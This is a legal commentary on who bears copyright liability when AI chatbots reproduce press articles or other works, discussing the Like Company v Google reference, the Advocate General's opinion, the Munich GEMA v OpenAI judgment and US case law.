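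The comparison with snippets is weak here because a snippet usually leaves out most of the article, while the dolphin summary was detailed and covered the article's key information. The co-authors themselves say that extracts are permissible only "so long as they do not substitute for reading the original article". But completeness alone should not count against Google, because a thorough account of the facts may contain no extract. The Hungarian court needs to measure how much of the article's wording was taken, and it has asked how to do so when different answers display different parts of an article.

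#### A new public

Infringing the right of communication to the public requires an act of communication and a public. A chatbot replies to one person at a time, but the co-authors acknowledge that the Court adds these transmissions together. They still think Gemini communicates its own new text rather than the article. This follows if the summary contains only facts, but not if it recognisably reproduces the article's expression.

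Their other argument relies on *Svensson* (2014), in which the Court held that a link to a freely available article does not reach a "new public", because the publisher has already made it available to every internet user. The dolphin article was also free to read, and the prompt named the site, so the co-authors say Gemini reached nobody new.

This is probably their weakest argument about outputs. A link sends readers to the publisher's page, which the publisher controls and can take down. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a school had posted on its own website a photograph that a pupil had copied from a freely accessible travel site. The Court held that the school had communicated the photograph to a new public. Displaying an article's expression in a chatbot's own answer seems closer to what the school did than to linking. The co-authors do not discuss *Renckhoff* in their analysis of the new public.

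#### The Advocate General's answer

Szpunar agrees with the co-authors that facts are free, but he does not accept that chatbot summaries are generally safe. The fullest press account of his reasoning on outputs is in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026). He considers two factors in deciding whether a chatbot's use of an article counts as reproduction:

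- whether the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or a technical barrier against scraping;
- whether the answer only restates facts, or reproduces the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to open the original.

In Frosio's view, a chatbot will generally infringe the right of making available if an article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in its answers to relevant queries. Publishers must therefore show more than one suspicious answer, but a provider cannot defend itself merely by pointing out that each user received a separate reply.

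Google could still win under Szpunar's approach on the known facts of the dolphin summary, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as a defeat for the company. The co-authors say the article was on the open web with no paywall or technical restriction, which would settle the question of access in Google's favour. If the summary took only facts, it did not reproduce the article either. Like Company would need to show that the article's wording was recognisable in the summary and, for its claim about making available, that this happened systematically. One answer to a prompt that Like Company wrote itself would not show a systematic practice.

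## Who answers for an infringing output

When a chatbot's answer contains an infringing copy, a court has to decide who made that copy. In the LawPod interview, Frosio treated AI systems as neutral tools and favoured holding the user liable if the developer had put standard safeguards in place. That condition is unusual because copyright liability is generally strict, so being careful is normally no defence.

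Bonadio and colleagues develop this view into a rule. They consider four ways of allocating liability:

1. The provider is primarily liable whenever its system reproduces a protected passage.
2. The user is primarily liable, and the provider becomes liable only if it is at fault.
3. The user and the provider are both primarily liable.
4. Nobody is primarily liable, and the rightholder can only ask for an injunction, a court order to stop or prevent infringement.

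They choose the second. In their view, the first and third would push providers to block anything that might be protected, including lawful quotations, while the fourth would give rightholders too little when a user clearly meant to copy. They therefore answer no to the Hungarian court's fourth question. They say that if a user asks Gemini for the text of a press article and Gemini displays it, the user, not Google, has reproduced it.

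### Five reasons for holding the user liable

The co-authors' main reason is that the user selects the work. She names the article, says how much of it she wants and starts the process, while the provider decides nothing about that article. They cite Court of Justice judgments that distinguish deliberate intervention from a service whose role is merely "technical, automatic and passive".

But selecting a work is different from supplying it. Someone who uses a photocopier brings the book, whereas a chatbot's user may provide only a title and leave the provider's system to find the text. In *VCAST* (2017), the Court considered a similar service, in which a company recorded and stored online the television programmes that its customers chose. The company still needed the rightholders' permission, because it was also giving customers access to the programmes.

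Even a precise prompt leaves the wording to the system. In *Like Company*, the user asked for a summary of one article, and Gemini's answer described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep. Rijo, citing Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, reports that the article mentioned no such pool, so the co-authors are wrong to call the summary accurate. The invented detail does not infringe copyright, but it shows that the user did not compose the text.

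Their second reason is that outputs are unpredictable, because a model's answers involve chance and a hostile user can put protected text into the prompt to draw out more of it. They conclude that providers should be liable for negligence, not for every protected passage a model outputs. A provider cannot foresee each output, but it can measure how often its system repeats protected text, as the researchers who extracted books from commercial chatbots did. The second reason also weakens the first, since a user can hardly have deliberately chosen an output that even the provider could not predict.

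The co-authors then argue that it does not matter whose servers the copy appears on. This is sensible, because otherwise a cloud storage company would be the copier of every file its customers saved. They add that designing a model does not make a company the copier of everything the model produces. They cite *Infopaq*, the press-monitoring case, where they say the copier was the party that "organised and ran the copying process for its own ends". That description fits Google at least as well as a user. Although Infopaq's customers chose the search terms, the Court examined the company's copying rather than theirs.

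Their fourth reason concerns exceptions that depend on purpose. EU law allows quotation for criticism or review, and only the user knows whether she wants a passage for a review. A provider liable for every passage would probably block many lawful quotations. This is the strongest of the five reasons, but it is a better argument for protecting users who quote lawfully than for making users solely liable. It also assumes the user knows what she is quoting. The exception generally requires her to acknowledge the source, which she cannot do if the chatbot repeats a memorised passage without identifying it.

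Finally, the co-authors apply a principle from the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. They say a user knows whether she is asking for a protected text, while a provider would have to assess billions of prompts. They compare each possible output to Schrödinger's cat, both lawful and unlawful until the user's purpose determines which it is.

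This works for someone who asks for a particular song, but not for someone who has never heard of the work she receives, because she would have to search everything ever published to discover the problem. A developer can compare outputs with its training data automatically. The co-authors partly accept this, since they limit the argument to "one-off, prompt-engineered reproductions" and say providers must reduce foreseeable and systematic regurgitation. With that limit the argument is sound, but it covers few of the outputs that rightholders are likely to sue over, which tend to be ones a claimant can reproduce in front of a judge.

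### Borrowing the rules for hosting services

The co-authors take their standard of fault from the law on hosting services. The safe harbour in the EU's Digital Services Act requires a host to remove illegal material promptly once it knows about it. The Act also forbids governments and courts from making hosts monitor everything they store.

Their main precedent is *YouTube/Cyando* (2021). A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users had uploaded, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran a file-sharing service. The Court held that a platform does not itself communicate users' uploads to the public unless it does more than provide the platform. It does more if, for example, it knows of a particular illegal upload and leaves it up, or if it knows that users generally share illegal material but fails to take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator.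 The co-authors would treat a chatbot provider the same way.

The safe harbour is hard to apply to chatbots because it covers information "provided by a recipient of the service". A prompt fits that description, but the chatbot's answer does not, unless it merely repeats what the user typed. In *YouTube/Cyando*, users had uploaded the recordings, whereas Google's own system writes the text that Gemini's users receive. The case also concerned communication to the public, so it does not settle who reproduces a work when a machine generates the copy.

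A German court may already have rejected the comparison in a case outside copyright. According to the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), the court ruled in June 2026 that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, are Google's own words, which makes Google directly liable for false statements in them. A blog is weak evidence of what a court decided, but the reasoning would easily apply to copyright.

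The legislature has also moved away from the rule that the co-authors want to apply to chatbots. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large upload platforms primarily liable for users' uploads unless they obtain licences or make best efforts both to obtain them and to keep identified works off the service. YouTube itself therefore no longer benefits from that rule.

They warn that strict liability would give press publishers a "super-right", stronger than the rights of the journalists who wrote the articles, because authors cannot hold a neutral platform strictly liable for what users post. This assumes that a chatbot is a neutral platform. If the provider itself does the copying, authors can also hold it strictly liable, and publishers gain no advantage over them.

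Rosati, in *The future of the movie industry in the wake of generative AI*, uses *YouTube/Cyando* to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She accepts that the user may be the direct infringer but argues that a developer or provider can be primarily liable as well. To reduce that risk, a diligent provider would need effective measures to stop users from entering certain names, words and phrases. A provider that was primarily liable would lose the safe harbour altogether, though she notes that an Advocate General took a different view in *YouTube/Cyando*. A provider also could not avoid liability by making users responsible in its terms of service, because the Court treated such terms as only one factor among several.

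4iP Council, an intellectual property research body, requested Rosati's study. Her reading of the case law is persuasive, but blocking words in prompts is a crude safeguard. A filter on a song's title would stop a critic from discussing the song and would miss a user who got the lyrics without naming it. Checking the output for long copied passages would be more precise.

### When the provider becomes liable

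The co-authors do not propose immunity for providers. On their account, a provider becomes liable if:

- it learns of a specific infringement, or of systematic regurgitation, and does not act promptly;
- it plays an active part, for instance by selecting protected content and pushing it to the public, or by tuning a model to repeat protected works;
- its design choices systematically produce copies and it has not adopted obvious safeguards.

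They expect providers to run a complaints procedure, check outputs for long verbatim passages, and limit the rate and kinds of prompts that people use to extract text. Rightholders could sue users, send notices to providers and seek injunctions against particular methods of extraction. They could also claim damages from a provider whose system copied systematically because it lacked obvious safeguards.

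These duties are reasonable, but they weaken one of the co-authors' objections to provider liability. The co-authors say strict liability would force providers into general monitoring, yet a check for long verbatim passages also has to examine outputs in general. If providers can run that check at an acceptable cost, liability for what it misses would burden them less than the co-authors suggest.

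A system based on notices also suits public websites better than private conversations. A record company can search YouTube for its songs, but it cannot see the answers a chatbot gives millions of people individually. A host that receives a notice can delete the file, whereas a chatbot provider has to prevent future answers, which may differ slightly from the one reported.

Claims against users may be worth even less. The co-authors say that Like Company itself tested Gemini, but Rijo's account of the opinion says the prompt came from "an unknown user". Either way, the publisher has no other user it can identify and sue, because it either wrote the prompt itself or does not know who did.

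Even a user whom the publisher could identify might not be liable, because the press publishers' right does not cover private or non-commercial uses by individuals. If an exempt user makes the copy, there is no infringement for which the provider could be secondarily liable. The co-authors would still hold a provider liable for its own active part in communicating an article. They also argue that blaming the provider for a user's request would make the exemption meaningless. A more natural reading is that the exemption protects people who share articles privately, while the right is aimed at commercial services that reuse articles.

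### The answers from Munich, Luxembourg and the United States

OpenAI made much the same argument as Frosio when GEMA sued it over song lyrics. According to the professional services firm PwC, OpenAI said that outputs exist only because users enter prompts, so the user makes the output and is responsible for it.

The Munich court disagreed. A headnote to the judgment, LG München I (2025), gives the test as *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. Operators of a language model normally have that control. It can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had trained its models on lyrics selected for the purpose, ran the models, and was responsible for their design and for what they memorised.

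This test seems better than a fixed rule in either direction, because it depends on what each party contributed. Someone who makes thousands of attempts to get past a chatbot's filters has taken control of the result, unlike someone who asks for the words of "Atemlos". The main difference from the co-authors' rule is that the Munich test makes the operator liable unless the user provoked the copy, whereas the co-authors would make the rightholder prove that the provider was at fault. OpenAI's appeal may change the result.

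Szpunar's answer to the fourth question lies between the two. According to the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would hold a chatbot's provider responsible for infringing uses of press articles if those uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The wording of the second condition echoes *YouTube/Cyando*. The contents list of Szpunar's opinion places this part under the question of whether the provider itself carries out the acts of use, so he appears to mean primary liability.

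He therefore agrees with Frosio that safeguards matter, but not that the user is normally the one who copies. Much depends on how the Court interprets "inherent". The co-authors mean businesses that depend on infringement, such as pirate sites. But a publisher could argue that a chatbot answers questions about the news by retrieving articles and reusing their wording. If the Court agreed, good safeguards might not protect the provider. Google also knows of the general risk, given its counsel's concession about memorisation at the hearing Hong covered.

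American law is more favourable to Frosio's view. US courts generally require "volitional conduct" for primary liability, meaning the defendant must itself have caused the copying directly enough. The idea comes from *Netcom* (1995), in which a federal court in California held that an internet provider did not directly infringe when its system automatically copied a user's post. In *Cartoon Network v CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court in New York applied this requirement to a cable company that let customers record programmes on its servers, and held that the customer who pressed the button made the copy.

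The cable case is a better precedent for chatbots than *Netcom*, because the company, not the customer, supplied the programmes. Its facts are also close to those of *VCAST*, where the Court of Justice held that the company needed permission. But a cable customer knows which programme she is recording, and the machine records only that programme. An automatic response to a customer's choice is also not always a defence. In *American Broadcasting Companies v Aereo* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that a company streaming television to subscribers was itself performing the programmes publicly, though the Court relied heavily on the company's resemblance to a cable service.

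### Three cases

Suppose first that a user names a well-known song and asks for the full lyrics. Under the co-authors' rule, the user makes the copy, and the provider is liable only if it ignored a notice, knew that its system regularly repeated lyrics, or failed to install an obvious check for long passages. A songwriter might well prove one of these against the provider of a chatbot that reproduces famous lyrics on request, but would probably recover nothing from the provider for copies made before the provider was at fault. The Munich court would hold the operator liable from the first copy, because the prompt was simple.

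Suppose a user asks an image generator for a cheerful cartoon plumber and receives a recognisable picture of Nintendo's Mario. She did not choose the character, may not recognise it, and had no purpose that an exception might protect, so most of the reasons for holding her liable do not apply. The co-authors' argument starts from a user who asks for a particular text, but they state their conclusion for outputs in general. Applied literally, that conclusion would make her primarily liable for an accident and excuse the provider unless such accidents were systematic. The provider should be primarily liable here, because it chose the training data and is the only party that could have tested for the problem.

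In the last case, a company takes a general model, tunes it on one newspaper's archive and sells the result as a research service, which sometimes repeats whole articles. The company selected the works, so the co-authors' reasoning suggests that it would be liable, even if a subscriber typed the prompt. They say expressly that a provider may be liable if it tunes a model to regurgitate protected works. They leave open whether the company would be liable if it wanted fresh summaries and the copying was a side effect, though repeated copying without obvious safeguards would still count as fault.

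Whether the original developer is also liable is harder to settle. The co-authors do not separate developer from deployer, a distinction that does not matter for Google because it is both. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann instead divide the generative AI supply chain into eight stages, from the creation of the original works through training and tuning to deployment and output. Different companies may control different stages, and their choices can affect whether the output infringes.

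On that approach, the company that tuned the model should normally be liable when the service reproduces articles from the archive it chose. If the service repeats a novel that the base model had already memorised, the original developer is the more obvious defendant, since the deployer may never have seen the training data. But the deployer is still the one that can filter the service's answers. A developer that has publicly released its weights cannot recall the downloaded copies, so sending it a notice after that would achieve very little.
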